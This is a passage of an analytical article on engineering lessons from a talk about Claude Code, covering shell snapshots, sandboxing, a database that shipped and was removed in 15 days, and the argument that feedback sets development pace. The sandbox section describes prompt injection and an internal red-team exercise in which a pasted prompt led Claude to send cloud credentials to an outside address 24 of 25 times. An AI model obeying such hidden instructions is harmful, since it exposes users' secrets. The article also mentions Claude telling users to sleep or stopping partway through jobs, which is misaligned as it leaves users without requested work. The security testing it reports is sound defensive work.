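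Wolff released the new shell to Anthropic's staff even though it didn't load their personal settings. Developers keep these settings in a startup file, usually .bashrc for Bash or .zshrc for Zsh, which the shell runs when they open a terminal. The file can define aliases (short names for longer commands), functions and environment variables. One variable lists the folders where the shell looks for programs. If only the startup file adds the folder with a project's test program to that list, a shell that skips the file can't find the program, and Claude can't run the tests.

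The new shell stayed on for "maybe a day". Colleagues told Wolff that he couldn't do this, and he concluded that people's shell settings were non-negotiable. "We poked and got poked back," he said. The release settled the matter within a day, though a design meeting might have reached the same conclusion, since most of the engineers in the room would have had a startup file of their own. The release also let the team feel how much faster the new version was, which persuaded Wolff to look for a way to restore the settings rather than go back to the old design.

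### The snapshot

The team decided to run the startup file once and save the result. Some startup files take a second or more, and running one of those in every new shell would add at least a minute to a job with 60 commands.

Claude Code starts the user's own shell, with all its settings, and saves the resulting aliases and functions to a temporary file as a script, which the team calls a snapshot. Every new shell runs the snapshot and then Claude's command. If the user has made `t` an alias for `npm test`, the snapshot contains a line that defines `t`, and Claude can use it without waiting for the rest of the startup file to run.

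The order of the lines matters, because an alias can refer to a function that refers to another alias. The snapshot also has to leave out anything that went wrong while the startup file was running, or every later command would have the same problem. Wolff spent three weeks trying versions on colleagues before he worked out exactly how to do it.

He then spent about seven months finding out how users had configured their shells. Some users' startup files prompted them for a choice and loaded different settings depending on the answer. Other users had set up an alias that required confirmation before deleting a file. The snapshot copied the alias correctly, so Claude got stuck at a prompt it couldn't answer. Some functions also relied on input, and the differences between Bash and Zsh caused more problems.

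According to release notes reproduced by ClaudeLog, the team made one repair on 10 July 2025, when it moved snapshots out of the computer's temporary folder "for more reliable Bash tool calls". Many computers clear that folder from time to time, so a session left open for days could have lost its snapshot. Faults continued. By January 2026 a user, Henry-Bonikowsky, had reported in *Shell Snapshot Generates Invalid Commands* that the snapshot was garbling some of Bash's settings and contained lines such as "heckhash", which isn't a command.

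These faults make a better case for releasing early than the Unicode ones did, because nobody could have collected every user's startup file beforehand.

The new design still doesn't do everything the persistent shell did. According to Anthropic, a change of folder now carries over to the next command only if the command succeeds and ends inside the project or another permitted folder. Variables that Claude sets with `export` disappear after each command, so users who need variables to persist have to supply a script that sets them.

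Wolff said that he and Claude had tried to think of another program that used this technique and couldn't. OpenAI's rival coding agent, Codex, now uses it too. *feat: POSIX unification and snapshot sessions*, a change to Codex's code, saves the user's shell environment in a file and runs that file before each command. OpenAI's engineers had run into the same problem, as Codex was missing variables and aliases because it hadn't loaded .bashrc. Their version also makes a new snapshot when certain startup files have changed, and it lets only the user read the snapshot file, since variables can contain secrets. *Config basics* lists snapshots as a stable feature that is on by default. Whether OpenAI's engineers borrowed the idea from Claude Code or came to it themselves, it looks sounder than Wolff suggested when he said that his solution still "feels a little hacky".

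### Why good tests didn't save the first version

The persistent shell had "a ton of tests", and Wolff had to delete them along with it. A test for such a shell might run `export MODE=debug`, then `echo $MODE`, and check that the second command prints "debug". If each command runs in a fresh shell, this test fails even when the code has no bugs, because the variable disappears with the first shell. Another test might check that a command starts only after the previous one has finished, but the team no longer wanted commands to wait for each other.

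Both tests would be good tests for a persistent shell. They check that the code does what its designer intended, but the team now intended something else. The cursor class's tests stayed useful because users wanted much the same behaviour after each rewrite. If the team had asked Claude to improve the persistent shell and keep all its tests passing, Claude could have worked on it for months without ever running two commands at once.

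A persistent shell can still be the right choice for an agent whose steps mostly depend on one another. Anthropic recommends one to developers who build their own agents, and tells them to run the commands in order if several arrive together. The design no longer suited Claude Code once the team wanted commands to run in parallel, a need that the existing tests could not have revealed.

### Adding the sandbox

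Wolff got more evidence for the new design when the team built a sandbox, which limits what a command can do to the user's computer. The sandbox took about 3,000 lines of what he called "really hairy stuff", but connecting it to the shell was simple. One command can start another under restrictions, so Claude Code can put the sandbox in front of the command that opens a new shell. That shell then runs the snapshot and Claude's command inside the limits. The sandbox code and the snapshot code don't need to depend on each other.

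Each command has its own process, so Claude Code can also sandbox some commands and not others. For example, Anthropic suggests exempting docker, a widely used tool for running software in containers, because it doesn't work inside the sandbox. With one persistent shell, the sandbox would probably have had to enclose the whole session. To exempt docker, Claude Code would have needed a second shell, which wouldn't have had the first shell's folder and variables.

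Anthropic introduced the sandbox in October 2025, a month before the talk. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes two restrictions that the operating system enforces on each command and any program it starts. A command can change files only in the folder where Claude is working, and it can connect only to approved internet addresses. The main purpose is to contain prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something Claude reads. Anthropic argues that neither restriction is enough without the other. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out the user's private keys, and one that could change any file could escape the sandbox and get network access.

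By default, commands can still read most of the files on the computer. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux user hasn't installed the software it needs, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without the sandbox. Anthropic provides a setting that blocks the commands instead.

Anthropic also wanted to interrupt users less often. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. When Anthropic's staff used the sandbox, they saw 84% fewer prompts. That figure doesn't measure safety, and other companies' projects may need more exceptions than Anthropic's do.

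An internal exercise in February 2026 better illustrates what the sandbox is for. A researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Its routine steps included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic tried the same prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented this, because the instruction came from the user and looked like ordinary work. Under the sandbox's default settings, a command could probably still have read the file. Sending the contents to a new address would have triggered a permission request, but an employee who already trusted the email might well have approved it.

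## Case three: a database shipped and removed in 15 days

The third case began with a feature that users had been demanding. The command `claude --resume` lists a user's past conversations about the current project and lets them continue one. Claude Code therefore has to save every conversation on the user's disk. Wolff moved the saved conversations into a database, released the change to users and then reversed it, all in about two weeks.

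The database replaced JSONL files, which are plain text files with one record per line. Wolff had just reorganised the code to keep conversations in them. The program saves each new message, from the user or Claude, by adding a line at the end of the file. The files were working fine, which Wolff later called the first bad sign.

### Why he wanted a database

SQLite is a database that runs inside another program and keeps its data in a single file. Wolff knew it was very well tested and developers shipped it everywhere, but he admitted he "didn't look that far into it". He had learned early in his career that data belongs in databases. At Robinhood the database had been his "rock", because it protected the company's data even when the application code was bad.

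Wolff also had to deal with new versions of Claude Code having trouble loading old conversations, because the format for recording tool calls kept changing. He planned to use Drizzle, a programming library with built-in migrations. A migration is a script that converts existing data when a database's schema, which defines its tables and their columns, changes.

Above all, Wolff wanted several copies of Claude Code to be able to save data safely at once, since some users have 15 or 20 open in different terminals. Success with Claude on earlier bold changes had also encouraged him. He told the audience, "When I say we were emboldened, I should say I was emboldened."

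### The 15 days

Wolff gave no dates, but Anthropic's changelog places the episode in late April and the first half of May 2025. He had held back the resume feature until the database was ready. When he merged the first version, a faulty dependency broke his colleagues' development setup, and the team had to revert the merge immediately. He fixed the dependency and merged the database again later that day.

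Anthropic announced the resume feature on 30 April. Less than a week after the merge, many people were complaining on GitHub that they couldn't start the new version. Wolff tried having Claude Code rebuild the database component on each user's machine, and the component's author got involved, but this "went nowhere". On 2 May, the team made the database optional. Claude Code could then start without it, but anyone whose machine couldn't run the database lost the resume feature. Wolff added warnings to explain this, since those users hadn't chosen to go without the feature.

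Wolff knew the database wouldn't last when a friend on the team wrote a change involving several processes and didn't use it. Wolff objected that such changes were the whole reason for having it. The friend showed him pages deep in SQLite's documentation about its limits when several processes share a database. Wolff announced in Slack that he was taking it out. The removal was easy because he had set up the change that added the database to revert cleanly, and the program could already run without it.

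The changelog's entries for May 2025 don't mention the removal. The database shipped in the last week of April, so a removal 15 days later would fall between about 10 and 15 May, shortly before Claude Code left its research preview on the 22nd. If so, the database reached only preview users, who had some reason to expect breakage. Wolff didn't say what happened to conversations already saved in the database, which reverting the code wouldn't have copied back into files.

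### A component that doesn't fit every machine

The crashes came from the way the team distributed SQLite. Users installed Claude Code through npm, the standard installer for JavaScript packages. Node can run the same JavaScript on any common computer, so one package normally works for everyone. But SQLite is written in C, which developers have to compile into machine code for each type of computer. The library Wolff used, better-sqlite3, includes this machine code, which makes it a native dependency. It can need different builds even on one computer. For example, the note-taking app Trilium needs one build for its server and another for its desktop version, according to Trilium Notes' *better-sqlite3 was compiled against a different Node.js version*.

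Suppose the library's developers have prepared a build for Linux on an Intel processor with one version of Node. It works for users with that combination. But if a user has just installed a newer Node, for which no build exists yet, the installer tries to compile the C code on the user's computer. This takes Python, a program called make and a C++ compiler. If any of them is missing, the installer can't produce the component, and Claude Code crashes when it tries to load it. Wolff ended up checking users' Python settings to install a JavaScript program, which he took as another sign that his approach was wrong. The problem wasn't limited to Claude Code. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / WiseLibs/better-sqlite3 issues and pull requests* includes a report from somebody who couldn't start Nuxt, a tool for building websites, because it "could not locate the bindings file".

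Using the product in-house had given the team little warning. Wolff said that Anthropic's strict security makes it hard to set up something like a Windows machine, and that the developers' own computers didn't show how common the problem would be. The team got no error reports from users' machines either, because the program crashed before it could send them.

Wolff's advice never to distribute a native dependency through npm is too broad, because Anthropic now does something similar. On 17 April 2026, Anthropic changed the npm package to install a prebuilt native program for each platform instead of JavaScript. Such a program could include a copy of SQLite that Anthropic had already tested on that platform.

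Newer versions of Node also have SQLite built in. The release notes *github Lexus2016/claude-code-studio v5.33.0*, for an unofficial companion tool, describe using it on Node 22.5 and later so that users can skip the compiling. In 2025, relying on it would have excluded many people on older versions of Node. Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude Code installation and authentication* gives Node 18 as the minimum.

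Later that year, users of Cursor CLI, a rival coding agent, had a similar problem. In a forum thread titled *Cursor CLI throwing SQLITE error*, a user of an August 2025 version reported that every message failed because the program couldn't open its database. Another user with the same problem suspected that the SQLite component didn't match the C library on his computer.

### Two terminals that write at once

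A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as a single operation. Wolff showed the audience two transactions that both read and then both try to write. In this version of his example, two terminals are adding to a conversation that has ten messages.

| Step | Terminal A | Terminal B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Begins, and reads that there are 10 messages | |
| 2 | | Begins, and reads that there are 10 messages |
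| 3 | Writes message 11 and finishes | |
| 4 | | Tries to write message 11 and gets an error |

This is how SQLite is supposed to behave. SQLite's *Transaction* explains that any number of transactions can read at once but only one can write. If a transaction starts by reading and later tries to write, the write fails if another connection has changed the database since the read began. Terminal B still has the old view, with ten messages. Letting it write would "fork the history" of the file, according to SQLite's documentation, and the conversation might end up with two different messages numbered 11, the kind of damage Wolff had wanted a database to prevent.

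He complained that the program can't just retry, and this is true of the write on its own. Terminal B would get the same error every time because its view of the data is out of date. It has to abandon the whole transaction, begin again and read the new count. A timeout, which normally makes SQLite wait for its turn, doesn't help because the error comes back immediately in this situation, according to a guide that Willison (2024) quoted on SQLite's forum in *Help understanding the effect of BEGIN IMMEDIATE*.

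A well-known remedy, which Wolff didn't mention, is to start the transaction in both terminals with `BEGIN IMMEDIATE` instead of `BEGIN`. Each terminal must then get the right to write before it reads anything. If terminal A gets it first, terminal B waits until A has finished, then reads that there are 11 messages and writes message 12. B can still get an error if A takes too long, but it can safely try again because it hasn't read anything yet. *What to do about SQLITE_BUSY errors despite setting a timeout*, written after one of its author's projects ran into these errors, recommends the same fix.

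The fault was therefore mostly in how the program used SQLite, although SQLite's default setting makes the mistake easy. Willison had gone to the forum because he wasn't sure whether his own project needed `BEGIN IMMEDIATE`.

Wolff was right that SQLite locks the whole database for each write, whereas PostgreSQL, the database he was used to, can lock a single row. This might not have mattered much for saving messages. If 20 terminals wrote at the same moment and each write took 5 milliseconds (an invented figure), the last terminal would wait 95 milliseconds, plus any delay between retries.

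### Changing a table that already has data

Suppose one table holds conversations and another holds their messages. A foreign key constraint makes the database reject any message that belongs to a conversation that doesn't exist. With the clause `ON DELETE CASCADE`, deleting a conversation also deletes its messages. Wolff had left this clause out of his schema and wanted to add it.

In PostgreSQL a developer can add a foreign key to an existing table. Wolff says SQLite doesn't allow this, so to correct this small omission the program has to create a new table with the right constraint, copy all the messages into it and delete the old one. It also has to turn off the foreign key checks while it works, which suspends the guarantees Wolff had chosen a database for. If a bug in the script assigns a message to conversation 8 when only conversation 7 exists, SQLite will accept the message, and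 turning the checks back on won't remove it.

This restriction comes from SQLite, but SQLite also has a command, `PRAGMA foreign_key_check`, that lists any rows that break the rules, so a careful script can find the stray message before it finishes. The harder problem for Claude Code was that the migration had to run on users' computers at startup. Even a short delay would be unwelcome then, and if the migration failed, nobody at Anthropic could see why.

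### An old version that erases new data

Wolff had wanted the database so that several copies of Claude Code could run safely together. His last discovery, which he called "super ironic", was that it made some mistakes more dangerous. For example, a new version might add a column for the code branch that a conversation is about, while an older version without that column is still open in another terminal. If the older version changes the conversation's title, it could replace the whole row with only the fields it supports and erase the branch.

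| | Title | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| The new version saves the conversation | Login bug | main |
| The old version changes the title | Login tests | (empty) |

SQLite carried out the old program's write correctly, and PostgreSQL could lose the branch in the same way. The old program should have updated only the title. The new version could also keep its extra data in a separate table that older versions never touch. The team has to plan both precautions in advance, because it can't fix a copy that somebody opened on Monday and left running.

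The team's pace made this more likely. It was trying to release every weekday, and some users kept sessions open for days, so Wolff expected to see three different versions using the same database. JSONL files are safer as long as each version only adds lines. An old version might not be able to interpret a line from a newer one, but it leaves the line in place.

### An agent that switched the other way

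SQLite can work for storing an agent's conversations. Hermes Agent, made by the AI company Nous Research, used to keep each conversation in its own JSONL file and now keeps them all in SQLite. Hermes Agent is written in Python, which normally comes with SQLite, so it avoids the installation problem that stopped Claude Code from starting.

Nous Research's *Session Storage* describes remedies for the other three. Hermes uses `BEGIN IMMEDIATE`, and if the database is busy, it retries after a short random delay so that waiting programs don't all retry at once. A single process writes the conversations, and the other programs send their messages to it. The developers once rebuilt a table because they couldn't directly change its primary key, the value that identifies each row. They also added a database rule that gives an identifier to any message saved by an older version that doesn't support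 identifiers.

All this has taken a lot of work. The schema is on its 31st version, and if Hermes can't save part of a conversation within 60 seconds, it abandons what it was doing. Wolff said that only a very mature project has real guards against these problems, and judging by Hermes, he was about right. Claude Code was about two months past its first release when he tried the database.

### Availability and consistency

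Wolff thought his basic mistake was misjudging what the product most needed to protect. Engineers use "consistency" for the guarantee that stored data always obeys its rules, and "availability" for whether a system works when somebody needs it. A share-trading company must not get a customer's balance wrong, so it may be better for its software to stop than to carry on with bad data. The worst outcome for Claude Code is failing to start. A missing message in a conversation is a nuisance, but the user can still do some work.

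The crashes were intolerable, but they were only part of the reason Wolff removed the database. From 2 May it was optional, so a machine that couldn't run it could still start Claude Code. He gave up on it because it also had consistency problems. When an audience member asked whether the documentation or the affected users had led to the decision, he said it was a combination. He added that he could have worked out the problems and written code to deal with them, but he had wanted "something bulletproof".

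### What is still wrong with the files

The team went back to JSONL files, which Wolff described as "deeply imperfect". A conversation can branch, because a user can go back to an earlier message and continue in a different direction. Every message after the first should have exactly one parent, the message it follows. The files can't guarantee that, and he said this causes bugs in the resume menu. Two processes adding long lines to the same file could also mix their text and ruin both lines. He hadn't seen this happen but called it "a landmine that's waiting for us".

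The first kind of fault was still turning up a year after the removal. In five days of April 2026, Anthropic listed these fixes, among others:

- Resuming a large conversation could follow an abandoned branch and lose the live one.
- A message recorded as its own parent could cut a conversation short.
- A saved file edit with no file name could crash the program.
- If the disk was full, Claude Code could fail to save messages without reporting it.

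A database with the right constraints could have rejected the message that was its own parent. The missing file name is similar to the problem with old tool calls that had attracted Wolff to migrations. A full disk would have caused problems with either design.

The files have also grown large. Willison (2025) had 379 megabytes of them in October 2025, even though Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter* counted about 2,970 files with 365,825 records on one developer's machine in 2026. But they are text files, so anyone can open them, and Willison wrote a small tool that turns his into readable documents.

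### Would an hour of reading have been enough?

Wolff blamed some of the trouble on "poor due diligence on my part", and an hour of reading would probably have revealed the two biggest problems. SQLite's page on transactions states the one-writer rule near the top and then describes the write failure he demonstrated. A search for installation problems with better-sqlite3 would have found reports from people whose programs wouldn't start.

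But reading might not have changed his mind. The same page on transactions explains `BEGIN IMMEDIATE`, so he might have gone ahead with a better version of the database. He also couldn't have looked up how many Claude Code users had machines without a suitable build, but he could have spent an afternoon installing the program on a few clean computers with different versions of Node. This would have taken longer than reading but far less than 15 days, and no user would have hit the crash.

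Wolff said the attempt "definitely would have been" a mistake if it had taken longer. Since it went so fast, he was glad the team had tried it. He still expected to use SQLite in Claude Code one day, probably for something like settings, where the schema would rarely change.

In his answer, he considers the burden on the team but not the users who couldn't start the program or the better-sqlite3 author who was drawn into the repairs. It also isn't clear why code being quick to write should be a reason to skip the reading, which takes an hour either way. His best argument is that nobody knows beforehand which change will need that hour, and engineers who each open five pull requests a day can't spend it on all of them. But a new component that can stop the whole program from starting is much rarer than an ordinary pull request, and this one had broken his colleagues' setup on the day he merged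 it.

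## Why Wolff says feedback, not implementation, sets the pace

Wolff didn't regret trying the database because the attempt had taken only 15 days. Near the end of his talk he extended that reasoning to software teams in general, in an argument with four steps:

1. Writing code used to be expensive, so teams spent a long time on requirements, design documents and debate to avoid building the wrong thing.
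2. Coding agents have made code cheap. Wolff said he could prototype any change he could think of by the end of a day.
3. A team can therefore test a design by building it, where it once had to argue about it in advance.
4. The only real advantage left is the speed at which a team learns.

He didn't explain the last step, but presumably he meant that competitors can buy the same agents and build just as fast.

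Wolff distinguished learning quickly from shipping quickly, though he thought a team had to ship quickly to learn quickly. He said software only gets better by changing, so a team that can change it faster can improve it faster. He had learned this at Facebook, long before coding agents, so that part of the argument doesn't depend on AI. AI adds the second step, which removes the main reason for planning so long.

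Two of his colleagues described the same change to Willison in July 2026. Cat Wu said that product managers used to spend six months agreeing on a detailed specification before anyone wrote code. She estimated that the time between having an idea and building it, once six to twelve months, had fallen to perhaps a week. Thariq Shihipar said he now favours rewriting programs from scratch, which engineers have long considered one of the worst things a team can do. Wu made an exception for infrastructure, where she said getting all the details right still matters a great deal.

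### How much a faster stage helps

Speeding up one stage of a process helps only as much as that stage's share of the total time allows. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the formula, p is the stage's share of the total time, s is how many times faster the stage becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes. The term (1 − p) is the share of the original time that doesn't change, and p/s is the share that the stage takes after it speeds up.

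Suppose a team spends two working days coding a change and ten more releasing it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Coding takes one sixth of the 12 days, so making it ten times faster gives an overall speedup of S = 1 / (5/6 + 1/60), or about 1.18.

| What the team speeds up | Coding | Release and feedback | Whole loop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 days | 10 days | 12 days | 1 |
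| Coding, ten times | 0.2 days | 10 days | 10.2 days | 1.18 |
| Release and feedback, ten times | 2 days | 1 day | 3 days | 4 |
| Both | 0.2 days | 1 day | 1.2 days | 10 |

Even if coding were instant, each loop would still take ten days, which is 1.2 times as fast as before. In 60 working days, the original team completes five loops. It would complete almost six with faster coding, and 20 with faster release and feedback.

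This example fits Wolff's conclusion but not his account of the old process. In the example, coding was never the bottleneck, so the team should have worked on its releases first even before coding agents existed. Wolff described implementation as the "thick middle part" of the old process, which sounds more like ten days of coding and two of release and feedback. In that case, coding ten times faster would cut the loop from 12 days to three, and release and feedback would take up two of those three. Making coding ten times faster again would save 0.9 days, while halving release and feedback would save a full day.

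Estimates of coding's share fall between these two examples. Boris Cherny said in a 2026 Platformer interview, *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, that he used to spend maybe 50% of his day typing code, which would cap the speedup from faster coding at 2x. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of the development cycle, for a cap of about 1.3x to 1.5x. Both figures seem to be shares of working time, though. A pull request that nobody reads from Friday to Monday takes up no one's working time but adds three days to the loop, so coding's share of the elapsed time is probably smaller.

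Engineers at Microsoft describe the same limit in *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues, 2026). They have observed, from inside a large organisation, that even a tenfold improvement in coding productivity leads to only modest gains across the whole development process. Their paper is about their own system for speeding up the other stages.

The formula covers one change at a time, but engineers can start the next change while they wait for feedback on the last. An engineer who cuts the time per change from two days to a fifth of a day can start 50 changes, rather than five, in ten days, but the team still waits ten days to learn about each one. The same reviewers also have to handle all 50 changes, and users who run into a problem may not be able to tell which change caused it. *The Final Bottleneck*, a blog post from February 2026, suggests limiting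 the input when one part of a pipeline becomes dramatically faster, which is close to the opposite of what Wolff recommended. Its example is Pi, an open source project that automatically closes pull requests unless they come from trusted people.

### His advice

Most of Wolff's advice was about shortening the ten days. He called continuous deployment, where each change is released as soon as it is ready, "the gold standard". Anthropic's staff already got Claude Code this way, and he wanted to offer it to some outside users too. A finished change waits a week on average if a team releases every two weeks, but only half a day if it releases daily. He also wanted CI to run very fast, since slow checks hold up every change behind them.

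Releasing this often means releasing more mistakes, so he wanted them to be easy to undo. He recommended feature flags and a modular design, which lets a team remove one part without disturbing the rest, as he had done with the database. Ideally, he said, rolling back a bad release should only require moving a pointer.

Suppose version 41 works and version 42 crashes. If the company keeps both, and a label called "latest" determines which one the installer downloads, it can move the label back to 41 almost immediately. Otherwise the team has to revert the code, build it, run the tests and publish version 43 while the program keeps crashing for users. Moving the label doesn't stop copies of version 42 that are already running, or remove any data they have saved to the user's disk in a new format.

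His advice on features was to "ship everything, and then edit later" instead of working out in advance how each one fits the product. He said people have to suppress their egos a lot to do this, because two friends may build similar features and then have to choose between them. He admitted that this approach left Claude Code with a bunch of overlapping features. By July 2026, the team had a bar for internal use and was more selective about what it offered the public.

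He also asked for "very sensitive evals" that could detect whether a small change to Claude's instructions helped or hurt. Such evals need many attempts. Suppose Claude completes 80% of tasks with the old instructions and 82% with the new ones. With 100 independent attempts at each, chance alone typically moves the difference by five or six percentage points, enough to hide the improvement. With 10,000 attempts at each, chance typically moves it by about half a point.

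Eight months later, Wu told Willison that the team still wasn't completely confident that a change to the instructions improved the product. The team was turning complaints into evals, starting with the most important. For example, users disliked it when Claude told them to go to sleep, or finished two parts of a five-part job and asked whether to continue. Once the team has an eval for a complaint, it can catch the fault before a release instead of waiting for users to report it again.

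Wolff also suggested using AI to turn bug reports into something the team could act on, and colleagues have since described doing this. Cherny told Platformer that an automated routine collects feedback from X and Threads every 30 minutes, although he still prefers to answer people himself. Fiona Fung, the director of engineering for Claude Code, used to go through customer feedback every morning. She says in *Running an AI-native engineering org* (Fung, 2026) that Claude now summarises it in the background.

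Wolff applied the same idea to his own habits. A couple of weeks before the talk, he had Claude read his saved conversations and identify which prompts led to long stretches of useful work. Claude found that he got much better results when he gave a requirement together with a constraint and the reason for it. It also advised him to abandon a conversation once he kept repeating that something wasn't working.

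### How well the three episodes support the argument

Wolff chose the three episodes himself, all from one product, and had no comparison group. Nobody built the same text input or shell after a month of planning, so there is no way to know whether planning would have taken longer or produced fewer faults. He did include a failure, and said that a team without failures isn't experimenting enough. But this makes his argument hard to test, because both successes and failures can be counted as evidence for it.

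The shell episode also doesn't fit well with the idea that code takes a day to write. A prototype may take a day, but Wolff acknowledged that getting it into production is a separate question. He needed three weeks to work out the snapshot and about seven months to find out what users had in their startup files. Much of that time went on learning about users, which supports his conclusion that feedback sets the pace, but Claude's wrong guesses about Node were an implementation problem.

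Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti (2026), researchers at the University of St. Gallen, reach a similar but more qualified conclusion in *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce*. They describe an exam-grading program that Weber built with a coding assistant, without writing any code by hand. She had a first version in three working days. One feature, a report for students, passed its tests but was still wrong, because she had specified checkboxes for each marking criterion when students needed feedback they could read. Fixing it took two revisions, each done in minutes. The researchers conclude that when people can't easily say what they need, building something and reacting to it now takes less effort than trying to specify it.

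They don't recommend this for everything. Weber could know the legal requirements, the structure of the data and the main steps of grading in advance, so she specified them first and wrote tests for them. By the same standard, Wolff was right to learn about users' startup files by releasing the shell, but he could have looked up Unicode's rules and SQLite's locking beforehand.

Weber was the developer, the user and the expert on grading, so she could judge each version immediately. Even so, checking the results limited her progress more than writing the code did. In the worst fault, edits to one exam appeared in another. Several hundred tests had missed it, and a person found it by using the program. This is one developer's account of her own project, but it supports Wolff's view that feedback is the bottleneck.

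Wolff's answers to the audience suggest that code produced with little effort can also cause problems later. He said he sometimes looks at the team's main code and wonders how "this crap code" got in. He blamed how hard it is to make yourself review everything Claude writes. He had also wasted time on what he and Claude wrongly believed was a gigantic bug. Fast feedback doesn't help much if the team misreads it, and he said he now looks for several signs that he is on the right path.

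The August 2026 threedots.tech post *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* treats poor understanding as the main problem. Its author had generated 50,000 lines of code for a feature that seemed simple at first. The code appeared to work, which would have been enough for a side project, but the author thought the risk of an outage was too great to use it in production without reading it. If reading it takes weeks, the team loses much of the time it saved by generating the code.

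### Teams with different users

The Claude Code team gets feedback unusually easily. Luca, in *Shipping like Claude Code*, concludes that not every team could work this way. Claude Code's engineers are also its users, so they can often tell for themselves whether a feature is good. A terminal program also needs so little visual design that they rarely have to wait for a designer. Wolff acknowledged to the audience that not everyone has the luxury of shipping a command-line program.

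Claude Code also has many users, so rare faults show up sooner. Suppose a fault affects one user in a thousand each day. A product with 100,000 daily users would produce about 100 cases on the first day, while the first case in a product with 50 daily users would take 20 days on average to appear. Releasing every hour wouldn't shorten that wait. Some feedback also depends on the calendar. A payroll company can't see how a change works on real year-end tax returns until the end of the year.

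Some other software can get feedback without users. Brooker (2026) points out that a website needs people to judge whether it is easy to use, and people are slow and inconsistent. But if system software has a precise specification, automated tools can check the code against it. An agent can then keep improving the code without waiting for anyone, which might shrink the ten days to hours.

In other fields, the problem is the harm a bad experiment can do. An audience member who knew that Wolff had worked at Robinhood asked how a financial company, with its compliance rules, could try things out and then remove them. Wolff said he hadn't thought about it in depth. He would start with internal tools, which face fewer compliance rules, and with the human processes that take so much time in finance. He added that AI could help with reviews and deployment scripts.

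This is sensible advice, but it doesn't address the product that customers use, which the question was about. Wolff had already told the audience that a financial firm's priorities are "exactly reversed" from Claude Code's. If a new feature sends customers' money to the wrong accounts, the firm can use a feature flag to stop further payments, but not to recover the money already sent.

Pavlenko and colleagues face a similar problem with databases, where some customers' work is so critical that any disruption from an experiment may be unacceptable. They propose running the new code alongside the old and sending it a copy of the real traffic. The team can then compare the two, while customers receive only the old version's results. A bank could use this to test a new way of calculating interest, but not to learn whether customers like a new feature, because none of them would see it. According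 to the paper, building such a setup is still largely manual because of the security and privacy risks.

### Who pays for the tokens

Wolff talked about the cost of implementation going to zero without mentioning the price of using the AI. Anthropic's engineers use their employer's models, while outside teams have to pay for tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies bill by.

Uber encouraged its staff to use AI tools as much as possible, especially Claude Code, and ranked its engineers by usage. Within a few months it had used up its AI budget for the whole of 2026. "I'm back to the drawing board," its chief technology officer said in Bratton (2026), *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. Willison (2026), *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, found the overrun unsurprising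 because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

Uber's cap allows each engineer $18,000 a year per tool, a substantial sum but well below an American software engineer's salary. Suppose engineers cost $100 an hour, and a prototype takes $200 of tokens and two hours of one engineer's time. The prototype costs $400, while a two-hour design meeting of four engineers costs $800. But the cap would cover the tokens for only seven such prototypes a month with one tool. At these invented prices, teams could test designs by building them, but they would still have to choose which ones to test.

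Cherny suggests that companies worried about token costs compare those costs with what they would have paid an engineer to do the same work. In Lichtenberg's report, his example was Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Bun's creator used Claude to rewrite it in another programming language in six days, and Cherny said a human team would have needed about a year. Lichtenberg warned against basing a business strategy on this case, because Bun's creator knows the program better than anyone else. Cherny also suggested that companies run their own trials by giving Claude Code to one team but not another, then comparing speed, security and polish. Wolff's talk didn't include such a comparison.

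A company can pay less per token without knowing whether the extra code is worth having. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Uber had cut its cost per token by August while quadrupling the number of employees using the most advanced tools. Uber didn't reveal whether its total use had gone up or down. In May, its chief operating officer had said it was very hard to connect AI usage to more useful features for customers: "That link is not there yet." By Wolff's standard, this missing link is a more serious problem than the cost of tokens, because a company that can't tell which features helped isn't learning any faster.

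### Where his colleagues saw the bottleneck later

Fung agreed with Wolff that writing code rarely slows the team down any more, but in June 2026 she named verification, code review and security as the new bottlenecks. When she joined, the team wrote a six-month roadmap that was out of date by the third month. It now plans work much closer to when it will be done, and discusses prototypes and pull requests more than design documents. This supports Wolff's account of planning. However, the bottlenecks Fung named mostly occur before a release, while Wolff emphasised what a team learns after one.

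Both could be right, because his ten days include everything other than coding. But a team needs to know how much time each step takes. Suppose six of the ten days go on review, one on release and three on feedback. Making releases instant would cut the 12-day loop to 11 days, while halving review would cut it to nine. Following Wolff's advice to ship everything would also send the reviewers more code. Fung warns managers not to "confuse throughput with success" and recommends tracking how long pull requests take, partly because this can show that CI is struggling to keep up with the extra code.

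At the conference Lichtenberg covered, Cherny said that bottlenecks move from one stage to another. At Anthropic, he said, the first was writing code. Once Claude Code had removed it, review became the constraint, so the team gave much of that work to groups of Claude agents. Maintainability and security came next. Amdahl's law would predict this, since speeding up one stage leaves the others with a larger share of the time. This shift also suggests that Wolff's answer was right for a particular team at a particular time, and that user feedback needn't be the slowest stage for long.

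Cherny was more cautious about the claim that code has become easy to produce. He told Platformer that when he calls coding "solved", he means the kind he does, on fairly new and simple codebases. The model still makes mistakes on the much larger and more complicated codebases that some of Anthropic's customers have. His own team was "constantly bottlenecked on good engineers" and was hiring as quickly as it could. But Fung says she now cares less about how much code a candidate can produce, and looks for people with a strong sense of what to build or deep knowledge of the underlying systems.

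## Case four: reviewing code that Claude writes

In March 2026, four months after Wolff's talk, Anthropic said that code review had become a bottleneck. Its engineers were each producing three times as much code as a year earlier. Customers reported the same problem, and said that many of their pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic offered them a version of the automated reviewer it already ran on nearly all of its own pull requests.

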